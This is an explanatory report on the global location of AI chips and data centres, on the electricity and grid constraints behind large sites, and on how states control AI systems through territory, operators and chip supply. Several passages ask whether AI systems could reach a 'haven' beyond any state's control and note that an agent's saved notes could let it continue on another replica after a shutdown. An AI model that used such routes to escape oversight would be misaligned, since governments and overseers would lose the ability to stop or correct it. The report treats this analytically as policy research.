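# Where AI computing power is located, and whether AI systems could move beyond the reach of states

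## What ties an AI system to a country?

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program that runs on physical machines. These machines use AI chips, which are processors designed or adapted for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, large buildings with their own cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. Every data centre is on some country's territory, a company owns the chips inside it, and some stages of the chip supply chain depend on very few firms. Many governments now treat this computing capacity as a strategic resource. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates have industrial policies to secure a supply of it, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe in *Compute North vs. Compute South*.

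### From the phone to the chip

When someone types a question into ChatGPT on a phone, the phone does almost none of the work. It sends the text over the internet to OpenAI, where ordinary processors check the account and decide which AI chips should handle the message. Those first steps can take place almost anywhere. OpenAI tells business customers in *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* that routing and authentication may happen abroad even if they have restricted the AI chips' work to one region.

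The message then goes to a place that has AI chips. Companies that rent chips from a cloud provider, a firm that leases out computing over the internet, choose a cloud region: a cluster of connected data centres in one area, which usually takes its name from a nearby city. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 187 such regions in October 2023. A later Oxford count, which ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises, came to 225, of which 132 had AI chips. (The later count covers nine providers and the earlier one six, so the difference does not measure growth.)

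The biggest AI developers also take over whole sites. One example is Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas. We assume here that the message goes to Abilene, because so much about the site is public. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research institute's database of AI data centres, lists OpenAI as the user of the chips but does not separate training new models from answering messages.

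Several companies have a stake in the site. Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* describes their roles as of May 2025. A developer called Lancium leases out the 900 acres of land. A joint venture of Crusoe (once a cryptocurrency miner), the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and a young firm called Primary Digital Infrastructure develops the buildings, with a $7.1 billion loan from JPMorgan for the second phase. Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI the end user. Oracle also owns the chips. Epoch AI records the owner of the chips separately from the owner or operator of the building, since they often differ. It treats all eight buildings as one AI data centre, its term for one or more neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, that house AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator.

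Inside a building, the chips sit in tall metal cabinets called racks. Oracle began delivering Nvidia's GB200 racks to Abilene in June 2025, and each GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) uses Crusoe's disclosed figure of 50,000 GPUs per building, which would fill about 700 of these racks. The message reaches a group of chips where OpenAI has loaded one of its models. The chips compute an answer, and the text travels back to the phone.

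Two measures describe the size of such a campus. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead. Each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power and needs about 147 megawatts in total. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is used to compare different chips. One H100e is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2023, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations per second. On 1 November 2026 Epoch AI put the campus at 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e. The quarter of that capacity in the last two of the eight buildings is less certain. Oracle had reported the other six as delivered in September, but Epoch AI dated the last two from satellite images and the pace of the earlier ones.

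### Weights, copies and agents

OpenAI mostly loads a very large file of numbers onto the chips. The model learns these numbers, called weights, in training. The weights and the software that runs them make up the model. In round figures, a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would have a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable disk.

Training, the computation that produces or changes the weights, occupies large numbers of chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Inference runs the finished weights to answer requests, and a single request can be tiny. The sample in Anthropic's *Data residency*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, has a 25-token request and a 150-token reply, where a token is a word or part of one.

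A replica is one set of a model's weights loaded onto a group of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. One replica can serve many people at once. Each session with its own task counts as a copy, so a replica handling 50 conversations is running 50 copies.

An agent is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task over many steps. To find and fix a fault in a program, an agent might call the model 40 times as it reads files, runs tests and changes lines of code. Between calls, the chips do not need to hold any of the agent's data. Another copy of the same model can continue the task using the agent's notes and files, which are saved on ordinary storage.

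### Three locations

Using an AI agent involves three locations that are easy to confuse: where the user is, where the agent's tools and memory are, and where the model's weights run.

The user's location is the weakest tie between an AI system and a country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many of the largest AI machines are open to remote customers through cloud services, so the people who use a machine may be in a different country from it. A user who travels from Lagos to Oslo with a phone does not move the model's weights.

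The other two locations appear in the settings that AI companies offer to organisations and developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers set the locations of storage and inference separately, though their options differ.

| | ChatGPT (eligible business and education customers) | Claude (developer platform) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved content, including conversations and files | One of ten regions | United States only |
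| The weights at work (inference) | Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates | United States only, or any available location (the default) |
| Connected outside services | Under the terms of each service's own provider | Wherever each service's own provider runs it |

A firm in Tokyo can have OpenAI store its conversations in Japan, but the chips that process them may be on another continent, because Japan is not among the three regions where OpenAI guarantees to run the weights. If a developer leaves Claude on its default setting, the platform stores data and executes code in the United States, but the weights may run in any country with spare capacity. Keeping inference in the United States as well costs 10% more. Even then, a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive may process its share of the data abroad, as Anthropic warns its business customers.

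Most available regions are single countries, but OpenAI's "Europe" region covers the European Economic Area and Switzerland, about thirty countries. A customer who picks it can't tell from the setting which country's police could enter the data center. A model can run only where someone has loaded its weights. For customers who confine inference to the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI offers only GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT.

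A government that wants to stop an agent could seize the disks that hold its memory. This may end the agent's task, but the model's weights would continue to serve other users. Shutting down the chips would interrupt every copy running on them, but an agent whose notes survive elsewhere could continue from another replica of the model, if one exists and someone gives it access.

### Why a program has an address

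Under any of these arrangements, a running program is still a pattern of electrical states in particular chips, and it lasts only as long as those chips have power and cooling. Copying the weights to other data centres can give the model many physical addresses, but it always has at least one while it runs. Users don't see the address because the app looks the same whether the chips are in Texas or Abu Dhabi. The Abilene site is at 5502 Spinks Road, and Epoch AI has found street addresses for 82 of the 96 sites in its table.

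Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI recognises them in satellite pictures by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, and estimates their power from the number and size of the cooling fans. The method has gaps. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans, though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips, and the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a good deal of computing power. Satellite pictures also don't show who is using the chips, and contracts between AI developers and the owners of hardware are often secret.

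The location of Amazon's data centres mattered to its customers in the Gulf in March 2026. Iranian drones hit two of the company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to an Amazon statement carried by Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the sites went offline and outages spread to banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that losing some of the chillers can take a whole data centre offline, so an attacker does not need to hit the computers.

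### Three means of state control

Short of bombing, a state can act on an AI system in three ways: through its authority over the territory where the hardware is located, over the company that owns or operates it, and over the supply of chips.

Territory is the most direct tie. A state can inspect a data centre on its own soil, refuse it a permit, cut off its electricity or seize its chips. Even a town has a little of this power. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data centres. Customers can use AI chips from afar, but the OECD, in *The geography of AI compute*, gives three reasons why location still matters, which are enforcement, shorter delays for users, and the jobs and investment that a data centre brings. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how enforcement could work, with legal checks when a developer's data and software arrive at the data centre.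 A state is much weaker outside its borders. It may write laws for computers abroad, but enforcing them is difficult, and other states may object.

International law also allows a state to assert jurisdiction over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes data centre operators as "jurisdictional hooks". A government could require a domestic operator to keep records of what customers compute in its foreign data centres, verify AI developers' claims about their use of chips, or cut off those who break the rules. The paper's examples of existing law are American and Chinese statutes that compel companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The paper distinguishes claiming jurisdiction from having control, because several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data centre.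 Which of them prevails depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and treaties.

The same authority covers the company that runs a model, whoever owns the chips. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department issued the order under export control law. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the grounds but said that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The department ended the order 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology policy. The order applied to the models wherever they ran, which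 no raid on a data centre could have achieved. It worked because Anthropic obeyed and could still switch the models off. Neither condition would hold for stolen weights or weights that anyone can download.

A government with authority over a major supplier in the chip industry can influence who gets new computing power. Nvidia, an American company, leads in the design of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The United States has used export rules to restrict China's access to new chips. A ban on sales does not by itself stop a chip that is already running in a foreign data centre, which is why Richardson and colleagues see authority over operators as a complement to export controls.

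The Abilene data centre is tied only to the United States, because it is on American soil and Oracle, OpenAI and Nvidia are all American companies. Amazon's data centre in Bahrain is tied to two states, since it is on Bahraini territory but belongs to an American company. One state may be able to stop a system but see no reason to, while another badly wants to stop it but has no authority over the building, the operator or the chips. A haven, as used here, is a place where computing could run without any state being both willing and able to stop it. Could AI systems gain a haven by spreading over many countries at once, or would they remain within reach of the few governments that have authority over the land, the companies and the chips?

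## Where is the world's AI computing power?

A government's reach over AI systems depends partly on how much AI hardware is in its territory. No public register lists that hardware, and according to the OECD, governments do not systematically track its distribution. Researchers have instead used three methods. Some count the cloud regions where customers can rent AI chips, some trace the chips through sales figures and customs records, and some estimate the size of individual data centres from satellite pictures and building permits. These methods measure different things, so a country such as Malaysia can look minor by one and important by another.

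The AI boom has relied mostly on private clusters, which a company uses itself or rents to another, and on the public cloud, where many customers share the hardware. The older rankings of scientific supercomputers are therefore little help in locating AI computing power. In OECD figures that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite, China had 32% of the machines on the TOP500 list, the United States 25% and the European Union 21%. Governments typically paid for these machines with academic and military work in mind, and most are poorly suited to training AI models.

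### Counting cloud regions

The public cloud is the easiest part of the world's AI hardware to map, because providers have to tell customers where they can rent each chip. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer interfaces of six providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. For each cloud region they recorded the country and whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia GPUs. They found three of the five: the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, which was new that year and the most powerful chip for training common AI models. No provider offered the other two, the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had introduced to get around American restrictions on exports to China.

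Of the 187 regions, 101 had at least one of these GPUs. These regions were in 30 countries or territories (the census counts Hong Kong separately from mainland China). Mainland China had 27 of them and the United States 22, together almost half the total. Only nine regions offered the newest chip, the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Two thirds of the Chinese regions with GPUs had nothing newer than the V100.

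Lehdonvirta and colleagues use these differences to divide the world into three classes. "Compute North" countries host chips that are relevant for developing AI, which means training. "Compute South" countries host chips that are more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud AI chips at all. Sorting the census data by the newest chip on offer gives these lists:

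| Class | Newest chip | Countries and territories, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North (17) | A100 or H100 | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Compute South (13) | V100 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
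| Compute Desert | None | Nine with cloud regions but no GPUs (Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, the United Arab Emirates), and every country without a region |

The OECD counts 13 member countries with public cloud hardware for both training and deployment, and four with hardware for deployment only. Dividing training chips from deployment chips at the A100 gives the same totals. The classes describe what the chips are good for, but a V100 can still train a small model, and an A100 can still run a chatbot.

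ITPro reports that the 132 regions with AI chips in the later Oxford count were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training. The 2023 count had 30 countries, 17 of them with training infrastructure. Some of the rise may come from the three providers added in the later count. In both counts, most countries have no AI chips in the large providers' public clouds.

A region count is a poor guide to capacity, because a region with a few hundred GPUs counts as much as one with fifty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, three of whom worked at the big cloud companies, how many GPUs regions have. The experts said that the number varies a great deal between regions and providers, and that some regions have so few that only a limited number of customers can use them, or that only small models can be trained there in a reasonable time. None of the ten could or would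 give a figure, because providers treat this information as highly confidential. But they generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more GPUs of a given type than a region elsewhere. China has more regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but this doesn't show that it has more computing power.

The census also left out Google's TPUs, for practical reasons, and all private clusters. The omission of private clusters has become more serious over time, because companies such as Meta now put some of the largest collections of AI chips in their own sites, which cloud providers don't list among their regions. Even the nine providers in the wider count account for only a little over 70% of global spending on public cloud, according to the OECD.

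The map quickly went out of date. In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with GPUs. G42, an Emirati AI company, has since started building a campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that it would open that December with about 250,000 H100e. In the census, Malaysia had a single region of V100s. By January 2026 one site there, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, had about 280,000 H100e, compared with 100,000 at the world's largest data centre a year earlier.

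### How many AI chips exist

Calculating a country's share of the world's AI computing power requires a world total, and the best evidence for that total comes from the companies that sell the chips. Epoch AI tracks five designers that account for the large majority of capacity: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing. It then works out how many chips that revenue represents, using reported or estimated prices and Nvidia's statements about which models it was shipping. Gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars do not count. The evidence for the other designers is patchier and includes company disclosures and market analysts' work.

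Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts. A rough check supports this. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100's family) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Dividing the Abilene site's 1.02 million H100e among its eight buildings of 50,000 Blackwell GPUs gives about 2.5 H100e per GPU. At that rate, Nvidia's disclosed shipments equal between 11 and 12 million H100e. The other four designers and older Nvidia chips could plausibly account for the remaining few million.

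The total has grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or more than an eighth of the world total in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that compute capacity grew 2.6 times within a year. Applying this rate to the 15 million H100e of late 2025 gives roughly 40 million in late 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports a longer-run rate of 3.3 times per year since 2022, which would give about 50 million. The lower figure is safer to use, though both are extrapolations.

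Chip sales are an imperfect measure of capacity in use. Chips can take time to get from the factory into a working data centre, so some of those sold are still in a warehouse or an unfinished building. The H100e also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter most when a finished model is running. Epoch AI has built a separate index for this and estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. H100e therefore probably understate how fast the capacity to run many copies of a model is growing.

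### Following chips across borders

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI published these national shares in October 2026, basing them on customs records because sales figures don't show where chips went. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so almost every country has to import them, and customs records cover those imports. Epoch AI added data on domestic production to count the chips that China both makes and installs at home.

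That leaves about 18% for all other countries. If the world total is 40 million H100e, about 29 million would be in the United States, 4 million in China and 7 million everywhere else. Seven million is nearly half of what Epoch AI had counted worldwide about a year before. It is spread unevenly. The Johor Bahru site alone, at its early 2026 size, would make up about 4% of it, while most countries without an AI-equipped cloud region presumably have very little.

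Dividing the 18% among individual countries is harder than separating the United States from the rest, because customs officers record goods under broad codes. Nvidia classifies its servers under code 8471.50 and its separate GPUs under 8473.30. When computer exports from Taiwan to Malaysia jumped in 2025, Tom's Hardware cautioned that nobody can tell an AI server from a cheap laptop by the code alone. The jump might have come from buyers rushing to beat an American export deadline, or from goods passing through Malaysia to another country.

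A chip can also leave the first country it is shipped to without that country recording it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have to deceive the authorities in the country that applies the export rules and have less reason to deceive those in China. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, but it does show that a researcher who relied on Malaysia's export figures would count several billion dollars' worth of servers in the wrong country.

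Smuggling could distort estimates of each country's share of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all AI computing power in the country. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The median is about 4% of the world total of 15 million H100e, and the upper end is nearly 11%. A customs-based estimate that missed all of these chips would substantially understate China's share and overstate some other country's. Even at the upper end, the United States would still have several times as much computing power as China.

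ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, provides a second, independent estimate for China. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled, made at home or can use remotely, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100e. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models reached almost the same number, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that roughly a fifth of China's computing supply is located abroad and rented by Chinese companies. Customs data show where a chip is, which is what matters for a police raid, but not who is using it.

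Before these trade estimates existed, the usual figures came from a list of known GPU clusters. Using that list, Epoch AI put the United States at about three quarters of global cluster performance in May 2025 and China at 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also includes the United Kingdom in this group. The researchers compiled the list from news reports, company statements and similar sources, so it misses whatever owners don't disclose. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030.

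The American share is nearly the same in the old list and the new trade data, which makes it more credible because the two rest on different evidence. The drop in China's share from 15% to 10% is weak evidence of a real decline, because the 15% covers only clusters known by May 2025, while the 10% covers everything delivered since 2022.

### The largest sites

Satellite pictures and permits, with an occasional drone or thermal image, give the most detailed view, one data centre at a time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains how researchers find a candidate through company announcements, news, databases or social media. If they know the number and type of chips, they multiply it by the power that each chip's server draws, which is more reliable than judging by the cooling equipment. At the end of November 2026 the five largest sites on Epoch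 AI's list were these:

| Site | Place | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

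The ranking depends on the measure. New Carlisle has more electrical capacity than Abilene but about a fifth less computing power, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which do less eight-bit arithmetic per megawatt. The ranking also changes within weeks. On 6 November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, at 946 megawatts, in second place behind New Carlisle, but the later figure is 300 megawatts higher.

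Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2 this means a likely range of about 890 to 1,740 megawatts, and for New Carlisle 740 to 1,450. These ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which of the two sites has more power, but they are narrow enough to distinguish either site from one with a tenth of its power.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. The record passed 200,000 in February 2025 at Colossus 1 in Memphis, 470,000 in December 2025 at New Carlisle, and 760,000 in May 2026 at Prometheus. Colossus 2's figure for November 2026 almost exactly matches the trend. Every record-holding site in this period is in the United States.

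Projections for single sites are less reliable than the trend. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach about 1 million H100e by October, but it was at 770,000 in the November list. Colossus 2 exceeded its projection of 1.1 million.

The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a total IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead raise this to 20.4 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts, although the sites' average use is typically only 60–80% of capacity. The United States has by far the most large sites, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

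The sites abroad are fewer and smaller. The following figures come from Epoch AI's data of mid-2026, with the last observed size and one projection for each site that was due to expand:

| Site | Country | Last observed H100e | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 (April 2026) | 490,000 (October 2026) |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 (January 2026) | – |
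| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 (May 2026) | – |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 (April 2026) | 470,000 (September 2027) |
| OpenAI Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | None (November 2025) | 250,000 (December 2026) |

China's entry is the least reliable because its companies disclose so little. Even so, the gap between individual sites seems to be real. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

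### Frontier-scale sites and the unlisted remainder

The number of countries with a frontier-scale data centre depends on the threshold. If the threshold is half the computing power of the largest site, about 740,000 H100e in November 2026, the five largest sites all qualify, but no known site outside the United States does. A threshold of 100,000 H100e, the size of the largest site in September 2024, adds Malaysia and China. The United Arab Emirates would be the fourth country if G42 has kept to its schedule, and Indonesia is close behind.

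The largest sites will probably remain American for the next few years. Epoch AI also ranks sites by the power they will have when complete, counting only projects where construction has started, and the top five are also all in the United States. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The closest foreign rival is the campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI expects to have about 2 million H100e at the start of 2028, compared with 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

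Less firm plans would spread computing power across many more countries. Epoch AI's 2025 cluster list includes plans for about 500,000 chips at a one-gigawatt campus in France by 2028, another gigawatt at Jamnagar in India by 2027 and three gigawatts in South Korea by 2028. The computing power listed for such projects is often a rough guess based on the stated electrical capacity and the planned year. If even half of them go ahead on time, several more countries will have sites as large as today's American ones, but American sites will also be several times larger by then.

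Most of the world's AI chips are probably at sites that appear in neither table. The five largest sites have between about 790 and 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At those rates, the 99 listed sites, with 15.7 gigawatts in all, would hold between 12 and 19 million H100e, and likely fewer, because older sites have less efficient chips. If the world total is about 40 million, the list covers between a third and a half of it. Some of the missing chips may still be waiting for installation. The rest are in places that the list excludes or that its compilers have not found.

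Part of this is deliberate, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. It uses a lower threshold abroad to keep the coverage balanced. This leaves out older data centres full of A100s and H100s, and thousands of ordinary server halls that may have a few racks of GPUs.

The gap is widest outside the United States. If 28% of 40 million H100e are abroad, that is about 11 million, but the sites observed in the second table hold only about half a million. Adding Horinger and the growth that Epoch AI projected for Johor Bahru would still bring the total to less than one million. Cloud regions in more than 30 countries must hold part of the difference. Private companies, universities and governments hold the rest, in amounts that no public list records.

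A site can be small by 2026 standards and still be powerful. A 100-megawatt data centre with chips like those at Abilene would have about 124,000 H100e, more than the world's largest data centre had in September 2024. In the United States, a site just under that size could fall below Epoch AI's threshold.

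## Why are the largest AI data centres built where they are?

Developers choosing a site for a large AI data centre spend most of the search ruling places out. They usually start with power, because very few places can supply a gigawatt of electricity within two years. The power must be firm, meaning available at any hour, and the site needs a grid connection or private plant to deliver it. The project also needs land, cooling, fibre-optic cables, permits, lenders and reasonable safety from political trouble and attack. Many places can meet most of these requirements.

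### The power needs of one site

The Abilene campus shows how much electricity the largest AI data centres use. The calculation starts with the campus's IT power and computing capacity, then adds overhead.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per H100e | 824 MW ÷ 1.019 million H100e | 809 watts |
| With cooling and other overhead | 809 watts × 1.43 | about 1,155 watts |
| Whole campus | 1,155 watts × 1.019 million | about 1,180 MW |

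The factor of 1.43 is each building's total power divided by its IT power (147 and 103 megawatts). Where Epoch AI lacks these figures, it assumes a factor of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, so the campus at full capacity would need about one and a half times as much electricity as the city. At the more typical 60–80% of capacity, it would draw 700 to 940 megawatts, roughly as much as San Diego.

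More efficient chips have slowed the growth in power demand but not stopped it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

How soon a site can get electricity matters more than its price. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, while its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000. A developer who waits an extra year for cheaper electricity therefore loses far more than the discount is worth, so many accept expensive power that is available now.

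### Land, cooling, fibre and finance

Land is rarely scarce once a developer is willing to leave the big cities. The Abilene site has 900 acres on the edge of a small Texan city, and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have covered ten square miles of desert. The need for fibre connections rules out fewer places than it does for older kinds of data centre. No users are waiting during training, and a chatbot takes several seconds to write a reply, so most users would not notice the few hundredths of a second a signal takes to cross the United States.

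The need for cooling can make a place more expensive for data centres without ruling it out. UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the Emirates' AI plans, notes that the Gulf's heat raises the cost of cooling. In dry parts of Texas, the argument is about water use. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes a state audit of how much water data centres use, with possible penalties for companies that fail to report it.

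Lenders want a customer in place before they pay for the buildings. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the projects being built in Texas have both their own power and a customer. Money may become a tighter constraint. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. In its case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

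### Where the electricity goes

According to UA.News, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025 and may use 950 in 2030. The 2025 figure equals a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts. Of the roughly 415 terawatt-hours used in 2024, the IEA attributes 45% to the United States, 25% to China and 15% to Europe.

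AI chips are more concentrated than data centres as a whole. The United States has 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 but used only 45% of data centre electricity. The electricity share is lower because it also includes the ordinary servers behind email, banking and video, which are spread more widely, often close to their users.

National totals understate the strain that data centres put on local grids. Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but in Ireland they used more than a fifth of the metered supply in 2024, mostly around Dublin. A single gigawatt campus can put the same strain on a local grid that had no data centres a few years earlier.

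### Getting a grid connection

To connect a data centre to the grid, a developer applies to the local utility or to the grid operator, the body that balances supply and demand across a region. The application gives the site's location, maximum load and planned start date. The developer may also have to show that it controls the land and pay a deposit.

Engineers then model how the grid would handle the new load on the hottest afternoon of the year, or when a major line or power plant fails. They also model the data centre suddenly disconnecting, because losing a city's worth of demand in a second can destabilise the grid. If the model shows overloaded lines, the study lists the necessary upgrades and their cost. The developer signs a contract and posts financial security, and the utility orders transformers and builds substations and lines. The site can then draw power, often in stages.

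Each of these steps can take months, and the requests affect one another. If a 500-megawatt project drops out, the upgrades that the next project needs may change, and engineers have to repeat part of the work. Developers make this worse by requesting connections in several places and building in only one. Better studies also can't help if the region has too few power plants.

All of these problems appear in a filing by PJM, the grid operator for an area from New Jersey to Illinois that includes the data centre clusters of Virginia and Ohio. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes PJM's plan to study large loads and new power plants together in a single 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the current one. This implies that the current studies take about two years, before construction of any upgrades begins. PJM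 expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results are unlikely before the end of 2028. It forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those.

PJM was responding to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which told six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or change their rules for large loads. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the six replies. The operators use similar tools, such as deposits, proof that a project is ready, and contracts that make large users pay for upgrades. They differ on costs, on how often a site may lose power, and on whether a project must bring its own power supply. A developer's wait will therefore continue to depend on the region.

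The largest published queue is in Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, is mostly outside FERC's authority. In June it stood at 438 gigawatts, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August it had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

Most of the requested load will never be connected. If data centres still make up about 90% of the queue, they account for some 427 gigawatts, about 20 times the total power capacity of the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", as Kern reports. The size of a queue reflects how much developers hope to build and how little it costs to apply. Speculative requests still cause delays, because engineers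 cannot tell in advance which ones to ignore. A state law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within Texas, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the upgrades they need.

### Ways around the queue

The most direct way to avoid the wait is to generate electricity on site. Gas turbines are popular because a developer can add them one at a time and run them day and night if a pipeline is nearby. Kern cites a Chevron power plant in Texas that will supply Microsoft without a grid connection. However, small turbines are expensive and noisy, and the developer needs an air permit for their exhaust.

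Developers can also take over electricity that already flows to or from a site. Old factories and cryptocurrency mines have large grid connections, and their owners may be glad to sell or lease them. Elon Musk's AI company put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, moved into a bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas. According to Epoch AI's data, the site's AI computing power grew from zero in December 2024 to about 130,000 H100e in February 2026.

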